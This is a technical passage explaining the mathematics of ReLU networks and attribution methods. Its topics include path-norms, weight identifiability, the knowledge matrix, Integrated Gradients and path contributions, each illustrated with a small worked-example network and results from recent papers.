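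A more common bound takes the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of each layer and multiplies these sums. In the small network, this also gives 2 · 2 · 3 = 12. After the rescaling of u1 by 10, it gives 20 · 1.1 · 3 = 66, while the path-norm stays at 12. Gonon and colleagues prove that the product is never smaller than the path-norm and that the two are equal after a suitable rescaling. The path-norm can still differ between networks that compute the same function. Splitting u1 into two copies, with outgoing weights multiplied by 2 and -1, raises it from 12 to 24.

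Path-norms also bound the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. Gonon and colleagues computed such a bound for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. It was too large by about 30 orders of magnitude. Removing most of the network's weights reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, but it was still far too large to be useful.

Another bound compares two sets of weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that the outputs at an input x differ by at most

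max(largest absolute coordinate of x, 1) · (sum of the absolute differences between the path values).

For example, suppose we prune the weight from u1 to v2, setting it to zero. This removes two input paths, each with value -1, so the second factor is 2. The largest coordinate of A is also 2, so the output at A can change by at most 4. It changes by 3, from 2 to 5. For pruning, the sum of differences equals the drop in the path-norm, which takes two forward passes to compute. A bound based on the ordinary distance between the weights would depend on their scaling and could be arbitrarily loose.

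The theorem requires that no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, because path values determine the function only together with the signs of the weights. For example, ReLU(x) and -ReLU(-x) each have a single path with the value 1, since the two minus signs in the second cancel, but at x = 1 the first function is 1 and the second is 0.

Gradient descent depends on the scaling, although the function does not. At A, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from u1 to v1 is the activation of u1 times the coefficient of v1, or 3 · 2 = 6. After the rescaling by 10, the derivative is 60, though the weight is a tenth as large. Two networks that initially compute the same function can therefore learn differently. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses path-lifting to choose a favourable scaling before training.

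### How far the function determines the weights

Recovering the weights from the function takes two steps, first finding the path values and then using them to find the weights. The second step is well understood. Verbockhaven (2026), in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, gives an elementary proof that the rank of the matrix of derivatives of Φ with respect to the weights and biases almost always equals the number of these parameters minus the number of hidden units. The small network has 15 parameters and four hidden units, so this rank is 11.

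The proof uses a "skeleton matrix" with one row per path, one column per parameter, and a 1 wherever the path uses the parameter. If no parameter is zero, this matrix has the same rank as the matrix of derivatives. Every path through a hidden unit uses exactly one parameter leading into that unit and exactly one weight leading out. The columns for the incoming parameters therefore have the same sum as the columns for the outgoing weights, which makes one column redundant for each hidden unit.

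Verbockhaven turns hidden units into outputs one at a time to show that there are no further redundancies. Marcotte and colleagues had already proved this with a theorem from graph theory. The missing dimensions, four in the small network, correspond exactly to the rescalings, so any small change in the weights that isn't a rescaling changes the path values.

The first step is harder because the function determines only sums over open paths. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives conditions under which the outputs for a given list of inputs determine the weights, up to rescaling, among nearby weights. For almost all weights, a small enough change switches no gates, so the outputs are linear in Φ. The values of Φ that would give the same outputs then form a flat space, while the values that Φ can take form a curved surface.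 The outputs determine the weights if the two meet only at the current value of Φ. Replacing the surface with its tangent space reduces this to a calculation of matrix ranks, which gives a necessary condition and a slightly stronger sufficient one.

Inputs from a single region can't determine the small network's 11 unknowns, however many inputs there are. The region's formula has two coefficients and a constant, so its inputs provide at most three independent equations, and at least four regions are necessary. An exact explanation of one prediction therefore provides little information about the network's weights, even though it is calculated from them.

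Whether the whole function determines the weights depends on the weights themselves. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function determines up to rescaling and reordering the units. Earlier results required the layers to get no wider towards the output, or to be at least as wide as the input. But Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights where removing any unit would change the function, yet the weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing it.

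*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks with the same architecture can differ in the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter their function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimates how often this number reaches its maximum, using 5,000 sets of weights for each architecture. At depth 4, the share of sets that reached the maximum was 25% for layers of 5 units, 48% for 10 and 66% for 15. At depth 6, it was 1%, 3% and 5%. Most of the deeper networks in this experiment therefore seem to allow weight changes other than rescaling that leave the function unchanged.

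Networks with one hidden layer are simpler. In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) classifies all the weight changes that leave such a network's function unchanged. For typical weights, these are just rescaling and reordering neurons. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) add a second hidden layer and find additional changes of this kind.

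One of these arises because the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs. A unit there with non-negative weights and a non-negative bias never closes, so it acts as a linear unit. Reversing the sign of another unit's summed input, from z to -z, changes that unit's activation by an affine function of the layer's inputs, since ReLU(z) = ReLU(-z) + z. The linear units can sometimes cancel this change. The function then stays the same, but the reversed unit is open exactly where it used to be closed, so the function doesn't always determine the gates either.

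For typical networks in one class of piecewise-linear networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the weights that compute a given function. They also derive an efficient test of whether two networks compute the same function. In some networks they construct, the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all of its weights. Checking a deep network layer by layer can therefore miss some of the other weights that compute the same function.

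### The knowledge matrix

If the aim is to describe the function and not a particular set of weights, the local affine map is the natural choice. Armenta's matrix of contributions, with its extra column for c, is built from this map. It is known as the knowledge matrix and has the formula

M(x) = [J diag(x) | c],

where diag(x) multiplies each column of J by the matching input. The construction comes from *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020), which treats a network as a graph with a weight on every arrow. For a given input, one multiplies the weights by the gates and the input values. The result is a linear network that gives the original output when all its inputs are 1. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) turns this linear network into a tool for analysing predictions, and multiplying out its layers gives the knowledge matrix.

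The knowledge matrix is complete, since each row adds up to the output, but it determines the local function only if no input is zero. Raw images with black pixels don't meet this condition. At A, where the matrix is (0, 2, 0), dividing the first two entries by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives J = (0, 2), and the last entry is c = 0. At B, where the matrix is (0, 1.5, 1), x1 is zero, so the first entry is zero for any coefficient of x1. The formulas x1 + x2 + 1 and 50 x1 + x2 + 1 would have the same matrix at B but very different outputs nearby. Storing J and c without multiplying by the inputs avoids the problem, but then the rows no longer add up to the outputs. The stored pair is the same throughout a region and, together with the input, gives the output. By the theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret, a map with only one number per input can't in general have both of these properties.

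The matrix also depends on where each input's zero is set. If we measure x2 from 1 instead of 0, the formula for A's region becomes 2 x2 + 2. The value of x2 at A is then 0, and the knowledge matrix changes from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2). The entire output is now attributed to the constant instead of x2, although only the labels on one axis have changed. Image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from each pixel first, so the choice of zero affects every contribution.

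A small change in the function can change the matrix a lot. For example, two extra ReLU units can add a ramp that rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.00001. No output changes by more than 0.001, but for an input on the ramp, one coefficient increases by 100. Armenta proves in general that two networks can agree arbitrarily closely everywhere and still have knowledge matrices that are arbitrarily far apart at a given nonzero input. The invariance guarantee therefore helps with exact rewriting, but not with compression or retraining, which preserve the function only approximately.

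### Comparing different architectures

The size of the knowledge matrix depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. For ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, it has about 150 million entries. One can therefore subtract one network's matrix from another's, although their hidden layers may differ in width and their hidden units have no natural pairing even when the widths match.

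Armenta did this for ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet on the same 25,000 photographs. The distances in the table are root-mean-square differences per matrix entry, averaged over the photographs. The other columns give the CKA similarity of the last hidden layers and a distance between the predicted class probabilities.

| Networks | Knowledge-matrix distance | CKA similarity | Distance between predictions |
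|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 | 0.0169 | 0.442 | 0.342 |
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.0107 | 0.358 | 0.388 |
| DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet | 0.0180 | 0.539 | 0.354 |

The knowledge matrix and CKA rank the pairs in opposite orders. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet have the closest matrices, but the least similar activations and the most different predictions. Armenta suspects that differences in scale affect the matrix distances, and claims only that the comparison is possible, not that it ranks the pairs better than CKA does.

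Adding the same function to all 1,000 class scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but it changes every row of the knowledge matrix. The distance therefore measures a difference in scores, and it can be large even for classifiers that always make identical predictions. The experiment also doesn't test the main theoretical claim, which concerns different architectures that compute the same function. Armenta lists that test as the most important one still to do.

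### Visible and invisible changes

When the input changes, the knowledge matrix usually changes in ways that partly cancel in the outputs. Armenta splits the change into two parts. The visible part takes the change in each output and spreads it equally over the row's d + 1 columns, where d is the number of inputs. The invisible part is the rest, and each of its rows adds up to zero. The two parts are orthogonal, so

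(size of the matrix change)² = (size of the output change)² / (d + 1) + (size of the invisible part)².

Here the size of a matrix or vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. From A to B, the matrix changes by (0, -0.5, 1) and the output by 0.5. The visible part of the matrix change is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) and the invisible part is (-1/6, -2/3, 5/6). Their squared sizes are 0.083 and 1.167, which add up to 1.25, the squared size of the whole matrix change.

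The word "invisible" is somewhat misleading. If x2 rises from 1 to 1.2 within A's region, the matrix changes by (0, 0.4, 0) and the output by 0.4. Nothing cancels, but two thirds of the squared matrix change counts as invisible because the visible part must be equal in all three columns. For an ImageNet classifier, if one pixel value changed within a region, more than 99.999% of the squared matrix change would count as invisible.

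Armenta therefore uses a different ratio, coherence, which is the squared size of the output change divided by the squared size of the matrix change. It is 1 when a single input changes within a region. When several inputs change, it can range from 0, if their effects on the output cancel, to d, if they reinforce each other perfectly. Crossing into another region tends to lower the coherence, because the matrix changes abruptly while the output changes continuously. From A to B, the coherence is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

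Armenta measured the coherence of adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The study tested six attack methods on the three networks, with 120 to 200 usable image pairs for each of the 18 combinations. The median coherence for each combination ranged from 0.01 to 0.23, so most of the change in the matrices cancelled in the outputs. This is consistent with earlier findings that such attacks can drastically alter gradient-based heat maps while barely changing the scores.

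Attacks don't always produce low values. Armenta found medians above 1 for some attacks on two older networks, AlexNet and VGG, the highest being 1.72. Changes that aren't attacks can also have low coherence, such as the step from A to B, at 0.2. Comparing attacks with ordinary image changes of the same size would be more informative than comparing them with the reference value of 1.

Ranking the attacks by coherence gave a similar order in all six networks that Armenta compared. Attacks that stop as soon as the predicted class changes had the lowest coherence, and those that continue past that point had the highest. Ranking the attacks by the change in the outputs alone gave an even more consistent order, so the pattern seems to reflect mainly how much each attack changes the outputs. On a larger set of images with three networks, however, ranking by coherence was more consistent. Armenta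 doesn't claim that coherence can detect attacks.

### Detection and counterfactuals

*Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* proposed using the knowledge matrix as the input to a detector of adversarial images. Armenta tested this with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, using 16 attacks and six standard detectors fitted to unaltered images. Activations from the last hidden layer did better than the knowledge matrix with five of the detectors, and both performed close to chance with the sixth.

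With the best detector chosen for each attack, activations outperformed knowledge matrices on all 16 attacks, with an average AUC of 0.918 against 0.798. An existing method that combines several hidden layers reached 0.937. With one of the detectors, compressing the knowledge matrices to 16 dimensions gave an AUC of 0.817, and keeping more dimensions steadily lowered it to 0.590. The matrix's invariance to rescaling the units didn't help. This isn't surprising, because a detector works on a single network with fixed weights, so its features don't need to be invariant to rescaling.

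The second test was to find counterfactuals, small changes to an image that would make the network choose a different class. Armenta used each image's local affine map to calculate the smallest total change in pixel values that should put a chosen class ahead, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. There were 54 such problems, 18 for each of the three ImageNet networks. Every altered image landed in a different region from the original, and none changed class as intended.

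This outcome was likely because the most efficient way to change an affine score is to alter the pixels with the largest coefficients as much as possible. The solutions therefore pushed pixels to the limits of their range, which switched many gates. Armenta suggests adding the region's inequalities as constraints, which would make the predicted scores exact. But the constrained problem has a solution only if the region contains an image that the network assigns to the other class. Otherwise, the search has to move from one region to the next.

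## Contributions added up along a line through several regions

A region's affine formula is exact only inside the region, but explaining a change usually means comparing inputs from different regions. From B = (0, 1.5) to A = (2, 1), the small network's output falls from 2.5 to 2. A's formula, y = 2 x2, predicts a fall of 1, and B's formula, y = x1 + x2 + 1, predicts a rise of 1.5. Both are wrong because the straight line from B to A runs through both regions. It crosses the slanting wall a fifth of the way along, so B's coefficients, (1, 1), apply to the first fifth of the change and A's, (0, 2), to the rest:

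- x1 rises by 2 and contributes 2 · (0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0) = 0.4
- x2 falls by 0.5 and contributes -0.5 · (0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 2) = -0.9

These add up to -0.5, the actual change.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this kind of calculation in 2017 under the name Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline x', a reference input such as a black image, and follows the straight line to the input x. The contribution of input i is

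(x_i - x'_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the derivative is taken at the point x' + α(x - x'). The integral is the average of the input's coefficient along the line.

The contributions always add up to f(x) - f(x'). To get the rate at which the output changes as α increases, multiply each input's coefficient by that input's difference from the baseline and add the products. Integrating this rate gives the total change, because the output is continuous even where the line crosses a wall. The biases get no share because they stay the same along the line.

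On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to A, v1 is closed for the first half, and the network computes 2 - 2 x2. v1 opens at (1, 0.5), and A's formula applies from there on. The coefficient of x1 is zero throughout. The coefficient of x2 is -2 on the first half and +2 on the second, so its contributions cancel. Both inputs therefore receive 0, whereas gradient times input gave them 0 and 2.

Gradient times input shows how A's own formula produces the output of 2. Integrated Gradients divides up the change in output between the baseline and A, which is zero because the output is 2 at both ends. The method gives x2 a contribution of zero because x2 lowers the output by 1 on the way to the wall and raises it by 1 afterwards.

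The contributions also depend on the baseline. Starting from B, the same input A gives 0.4 and -0.9. If the baseline lies in the input's own region, the whole line does too, because regions are convex. Each contribution is then the coefficient times the difference between the input and the baseline. For A and the baseline (-0.2, 0.6), this gives 0 and 0.8. Villani and Schoots's formula for SHAP values gave the same pair, which is incorrect for SHAP, so the formula actually computes Integrated Gradients.

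### Computing the integral exactly

Software usually approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at evenly spaced points. In a piecewise-linear network, one can instead find the points where gates switch. Along the line from (0, 0) to A, the first layer's summed inputs are 3α for u1 and 1 + α for u2. Both are positive for every α above 0, so the second layer's sums are also affine, with 2α - 1 for v1 and 3 - 2α for v2. Only v1 changes sign, at α = 0.5.

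In a deeper network, the switching points of each layer cut the line into shorter pieces, and on each piece the sums of the next layer are affine, so each unit there switches at most once. After the last layer, the contribution of input i is its difference from the baseline times

(length of piece 1) · (coefficient on piece 1) + (length of piece 2) · (coefficient on piece 2) + ...,

with lengths measured as fractions of the line. This is exact unless part of the line runs along a wall, where the derivative is undefined.

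In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) use the same property in two dimensions. They divide a flat slice of the input space into finitely many pieces, each with its own affine map, and use the pieces to draw the exact decision boundaries of a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions.

Sampling can weight the pieces incorrectly. With five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, v1 is closed at two and open at three, so x2 receives (2 · (-2) + 3 · 2) / 5 = 0.4 instead of 0. The error appears in the total, which should be 0, and shrinks as the number of points grows. Sampling takes one backward pass per point and the exact method takes one per piece, so sampling takes less compute when a line crosses thousands of walls.

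### Contributions of hidden units

The same idea works for hidden units. Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, multiplies a unit's backward coefficient by the rate at which its activation changes and integrates the product along the line. In a piecewise-linear network, this integral is the sum over all pieces of the coefficient on each piece times the change in activation there.

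Along the line from (0, 0) to A, the activation of u1 rises by 1.5 on each half. Its backward coefficient is -1 on the first half and +1 on the second, so its conductance is -1.5 + 1.5 = 0. The table compares the conductances with the contributions calculated from A's formula alone.

| Input or unit | From A's formula | Integrated from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 |
| u1 | 3 | 0 |
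| u2 | -2 | 0 |
| v1 | 2 | 2 |
| v2 | 1 | -2 |

In the last column, the contributions in each layer add up to the change in output, which is 0, without any bias terms. The contribution of v2 changes sign. Its activation of 1 at A adds to the output, but its activation was 3 at the baseline, and the drop from 3 to 1 lowers the output by 2.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for groups of hidden units that contribute together. Their method, CODEC, first calculates each hidden unit's contribution to one chosen quantity, usually the score of the network's top-ranked class. In a convolutional network, it adds up each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components at a time, then breaks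 these numbers down into "modes", each a weighted set of channels.

A CODEC experiment on ResNet-50 used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten points per line. In every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations, and the concentration increased with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others. This correlation weakened in later layers.

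The modes gave some control over the classifier. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that weighed most in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that recognised little besides black widows. In tests on all 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes built from activations.

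This comparison favours contributions because, unlike activations, they are calculated for the score of the class that the network chose. The autoencoder never receives the labels, but the predicted class affects every contribution it receives.

In ViT-B, a vision transformer, modes of activations matched the classes better than modes of contributions did, but removing channels according to contributions still damaged the target class more selectively. So a component can indicate a class well without having much effect on the network's answer. Removing channels had a weaker effect than in ResNet-50, partly because skip connections carry information past a damaged layer. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

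The ten-point integration is practical to run, taking 4.1 hours for the whole validation set on one GPU, compared with 1.3 hours for activation times gradient at the input alone. A more serious limitation is that Melander and colleagues build their modes from positive contributions only, so the modes leave out the channels that lower a class score.

### Contributions of whole paths

A unit such as u1 can have zero conductance because its outgoing signals are all weak or because strong signals cancel. Splitting its contribution further, into paths, can distinguish these cases. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) take the derivative of each activation on a path with respect to the one before it. They multiply these derivatives together and by the input's difference from the baseline, then integrate the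 product along the line.

In a ReLU network, each derivative is a weight times a gate, and only the gates change along the line, so the contribution of a path is

(change in the input) · (path value) · (share of the line on which the path is open).

This formula is exact for ReLU networks once the switching points are known, and the fully connected digit classifiers that Liu and colleagues use are ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues nevertheless state that the contribution of a single path has no closed form, and measure the error of their approximation against a run with 512 points.

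In the small network, the paths through v1 are open on half of the line from (0, 0) to A, and those through v2 are open on all of it.

| Units on the path | Share of the line open | Contribution from x1 | Contribution from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, v1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| u1, v2 | 1 | -2 | -1 |
| u2, v1 | 1/2 | -2 | 1 |
| u2, v2 | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

So u1 is not idle. Its four paths contribute 2, -2, 1 and -1, which cancel completely, and the same is true of u2.

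Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is mathematically equivalent to influence paths, which Lu and colleagues had already proposed in 2020 to study how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Liu and colleagues add a systematic way of grouping paths, measurements of how much the paths cancel, and an exact search for the strongest ones.

They define the contribution of any part of a network as the sum of the contributions of the paths that run through it. All paths from one input add up to its Integrated Gradients value, all paths through one unit add up to its conductance, and all paths through one convolutional channel add up to the channel's contribution in CODEC. In the table above, the four paths through v1 add up to 2 + 1 - 2 + 1 = 2. For any division of the paths into groups, the groups' contributions add up to the change in output, and splitting a group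 further preserves its total. They call this property hierarchical completeness.

A group's contribution is defined as the sum of its paths' contributions, so the only substantial step in the proof is showing that all the paths together account for the change in output. This follows from the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The property is useful because it means inputs, units, connections and paths can be compared on one scale. One can calculate a group's contribution without listing its paths, by running the usual backward passes with everything outside the group set to zero.

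### Searching for the strongest paths

At a single input, one can easily find the path with the largest absolute contribution by working backward from the output, layer by layer, and recording the strongest continuation from each unit. This method fails when contributions are integrated along a line, because each path's contribution is then a sum over many points. A continuation may be open at some of these points and closed at others, so the best continuation from a unit depends on the route that led there.

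Liu and colleagues use a best-first search that builds paths from the input side. It keeps a queue of unfinished paths, each with an upper bound on the contribution of any path that begins that way. To get the bound, a backward pass finds the strongest possible continuation from every unit at each sampled point separately. The bound is the sum, over the points, of the absolute value of the unfinished path so far times that strongest continuation. The search always extends the path with the highest bound, and finished paths enter the queue with their exact contributions. When a finished path reaches the front, its contribution is at least as high as every remaining bound, so no other path can be stronger.

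Suppose we sample one point in each half of the line from (0, 0) to A. From x1, the strongest continuation to the output has an absolute value of 1 on the first half and 2 on the second. Since x1 changes by 2 and each half counts for 0.5, the bound for x1 is 0.5 · 2 · 1 + 0.5 · 2 · 2 = 3. The bound for x2, which changes by 1, is 1.5. The search extends x1 and finds four paths with an absolute contribution of 2. These are the four strongest paths, and the search can skip every path from x2, because none can have an absolute contribution above 1.5.

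The largest test used a classifier of handwritten digits with 12 hidden layers of 128 units, which has 784 · 128^12, or about 1.5 · 10^28, paths to each class score. The search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it needed 80 GB of memory on a machine with 36 GB. It is also not guaranteed to stay fast, because loose bounds would force it to extend many weak paths. The search cannot yet handle larger models. Storing the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, would take 2.5 TB.

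A simpler approach builds paths from the most important units or connections in each layer. In a network with three hidden layers, finding all of the strongest paths this way required searching about 100 times as many paths as requested when choosing by connections, and about 10,000 times as many when choosing by units. Important paths often run through units that look unimportant when judged by their net contributions.

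In the same network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths were enough to account for half of the change in output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer and nearly 10% of its units. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths, which is true of the fractions. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths to a score, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 units, which makes units the better choice for a short explanation.

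### An active unit whose paths cancel

The digit classifier with three hidden layers also contains a larger version of u1. Liu and colleagues searched the classifier's first hidden layer for a unit that is often active and matters to the correct score overall, but whose contribution is only weakly related to its activation, and chose unit 13. On images of the digit 3, unit 13 is active but contributes almost nothing to the score for 3.

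This unit is connected to the score for 3 by 128 · 128 = 16,384 paths. Their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, although they were about as large in total as in cases where the unit had a strong net effect, such as its positive effect on the score for 9 or its negative effect on the score for 8. Some units in the next layer had small net contributions because strong paths through them cancelled, and others because they had only weak paths.

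Replacing the black baseline with a grey, white or average image changed the totals little, and at least about 80% of the strongest paths were generally the same. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign because the unit's activation lay between its values at the two baselines. The activation therefore rose along the line from one baseline and fell along the line from the other, which, by the formula for ReLU networks, reverses the sign of every path that follows.

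Liu and colleagues then measured cancellation for all 128 units of the layer and every combination of digit and class score, dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute value of the net contribution. On average, this ratio was about three times as large for paths as for single connections to the next layer. Two more networks trained from different random starting weights gave almost the same distribution of ratios.

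Splitting a contribution into smaller parts can never reduce the sum of their absolute values, so the main finding is the size of the increase. That size also depends on how the weights express the function, because splitting a unit into copies whose outgoing weights have opposite signs adds cancellation without changing any output. The agreement between the three networks therefore suggests that ordinary training produces a typical amount of cancellation, but not that the task requires it.

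### Paths in a model of the retina

Neuroscientists have long known that inhibition can cancel excitation in the eye, as it does in uniformly lit areas, leaving a response mainly at edges. Liu and colleagues studied this kind of interaction in a convolutional network trained to predict how 36 ganglion cells in a mouse retina, which carry its output to the brain, respond to natural films. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, and each channel stands for a type of cell. Grouping the paths by channel gives 16 · 16 = 256 channel paths to each ganglion cell.

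The instantaneous receptive field is the gradient of a cell's response with respect to the film. For one cell at a moment of peak firing, the sum of three of the 256 channel paths matched this gradient with a correlation of 0.95. The strongest inhibitory paths ran into the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active when excitation peaked. This suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's response instead of constantly suppressing it.

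They also used principal component analysis to find groups of paths whose contributions rise and fall together. Four groups, which they call circuits, accounted for 88% of the variance in this cell's path contributions. Each circuit mixes excitation with inhibition and has its own receptive field. The four circuits contain 15, 45, 59 and 70 paths, so they are less compact than the word "circuit" may suggest.

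Other cells showed a similar pattern. Across all 36 cells, the first four circuits accounted for a median of 82% of the variance, and the absolute contributions added up to 6.2 times the net output. The main circuits of cells that respond to increases in light were more similar to each other than to those of cells that respond to decreases. A second model trained from different random weights gave nearly the same results for the main example.

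Melander and colleagues had earlier applied CODEC to a similar model with 8 channels per layer. They found that a cell's receptive field varied with the combination of active modes, from the familiar centre and opposing surround to oriented or textured patterns. CODEC treats each layer separately, while path contributions also include the connection between layers.

The predictions of the 36-cell network have a median correlation of 0.42 with the recorded firing rates, or 0.60 after correction for noise in the recordings. These results describe the models, so the circuits are best seen as hypotheses about the retina that experimenters could test by silencing particular types of cell.

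### Path patching and Shapley values

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, measures a path's effect by giving that path a different input, keeping the original input for the other paths, and recording how much the output changes. When the different input is the baseline, path patching addresses the same change in output as a path contribution does, but its result depends on what the other paths receive.

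The effect of the path from x2 through u1 and v1 depends on what the other paths receive. If they keep their values at A and this path receives 0, the sum of v1 falls from 1 to 0 and the output falls from 2 to 0, an effect of 2. If they receive the baseline and only this path receives its value at A, the sum of v1 rises from -1 to 0, so the unit stays closed and the effect is 0. The path contribution is 1.

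To avoid choosing one setting of the other paths, we can compute each path's Shapley value, which is a weighted average of its effect over all combinations of the others. With eight paths, this takes 2^7 = 128 combinations for each path.

| Path | Contribution | Patching, others at A | Patching, others at (0, 0) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, u1, v1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, u2, v1 | -2 | -4 | 0 | -2 |
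| x2, u1, v1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, u2, v1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, u1, v2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -1.92 |
| x1, u2, v2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| x2, u1, v2 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -0.92 |
| x2, u2, v2 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -0.92 |
| Total | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching with the others held at A gives a total of -1, although the actual change is 0. With the others held at the baseline, the total is correct here, but this isn't guaranteed. Contributions and Shapley values always add up to the actual change. They agree for the paths through v1 and differ slightly for those through v2, because some of the mixed settings close v2, while it stays open along the straight line.

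Liu and colleagues use a toy model that computes a + b - ab, in which the two agree for every path. They cite a 1972 theorem by Owen that the two agree whenever the output is linear in each path's input with the other paths' inputs held fixed. ReLU networks generally don't satisfy this condition.

To see how much this matters in a trained network, they patched the 100 strongest paths of unit 13 in the digit classifier in 3,001 settings, with randomly chosen units of the same layer set to their baseline values. The paths' contributions were close to the effects of patching them, and the differences were much smaller than many of the variations between settings. Patching all the positive paths, all the negative ones or all 16,384 together also changed the output by about the sum of their contributions. This is good evidence that the sums can predict the effect of an intervention in this network,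 though the tests cover only one unit's paths.

Liu and colleagues argue that patching makes one large change, which can push a network outside its normal operating range, while integration adds up many small ones. But the points on the line aren't normal inputs either. For example, the midpoint between a black baseline and a photograph is the photograph at half brightness, and the network's gates at that point affect the contributions as much as its gates at the original photograph.

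### An attribution built from outputs instead of derivatives

Integrated Gradients is often justified by axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider three: completeness with respect to a baseline, linearity (the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions), and sensitivity (an input that never affects the output receives zero). They prove that on a smooth function, any method that satisfies all three equals the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the function, the remainder is at most a constant times the function's greatest curvature. They take this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive, because different methods that satisfy them must give similar results.

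They suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the network slightly and then shrinking the smoothing to zero. But the slope of a ReLU network jumps at a wall, so the curvature of the smoothed version grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, and the bound on the remainder becomes useless. In the small network, the two methods' results needn't be similar. At the input (1, 1), in A's region, gradient times input assigns 2 to x2, while Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) assigns it 0.

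Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose an alternative that keeps linearity, drops the other two axioms, and requires functions with nearly the same outputs to have nearly the same attributions. Integrated Gradients violates this requirement. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000(x1 - x2)) to a network changes no output by more than 0.001. But along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it raises the coefficient of x1 by 1 and lowers that of x2 by 1, so their contributions change by 1 and -1.

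By a classical theorem, every method that meets both requirements is a weighted average, or more generally an integral, of the function's outputs over the input space, with a separate weighting for each feature. Choosing an attribution method then means choosing the weightings. For a piecewise-linear network, the integral becomes a sum over all linear regions, where each region contributes its total weight times the value of its affine formula at its centre of mass. The sum is exact once the weightings are fixed, but it requires the full list of regions, so for larger models the integral is estimated by random sampling.

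One natural choice of weighting fixes a feature at its actual value and averages the output over all values of the others. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the small network computes 2 - 2 x2 below x2 = 0.5 and 2 x2 above it. At (1, 1), fixing x1 at 1 and averaging over x2 gives 0.5 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 1.5 = 1.5, where each 1.5 is the value of a formula at the middle of its half. Fixing x2 at 1 gives 2. Each result is the network's average output when one feature has a given value. The two results add up to 3.5, which is neither the output, 2, nor the change since (0, 0), which is 0. x1 receives 1.5 even though it has no effect on the output anywhere in that square.

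## Explanations that keep or favour some of the paths

The full sum over paths includes both paths that support a decision and paths that oppose it. At A = (2, 1), for example, the two kinds cancel completely for x1. On photographs, the full sum tends to give noisy maps in which positive and negative pixels lie side by side. Several methods therefore leave out some paths or give them less weight, to show more clearly what supports a class.

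Leaving out paths can change the explanation a lot. If we keep only the paths through u1, the contributions of x1 and x2 change from 0 and 2 to 2 and 1, and their coefficients change from (0, 2) to (1, 1). x1 now appears to raise the output, although it has no effect anywhere in A's region. The new coefficients are those of B's region, where u2 is closed. Dropping the paths through a unit gives an exact explanation of a different network, without that unit and with all other gates frozen.

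Guided Backpropagation, a method from 2014, does this automatically. Ruiz and colleagues describe it as an ordinary backward pass that sets negative signals to zero along the way. At A, the backward coefficient of u2 is -1, so the method drops u2 and keeps exactly the paths through u1.

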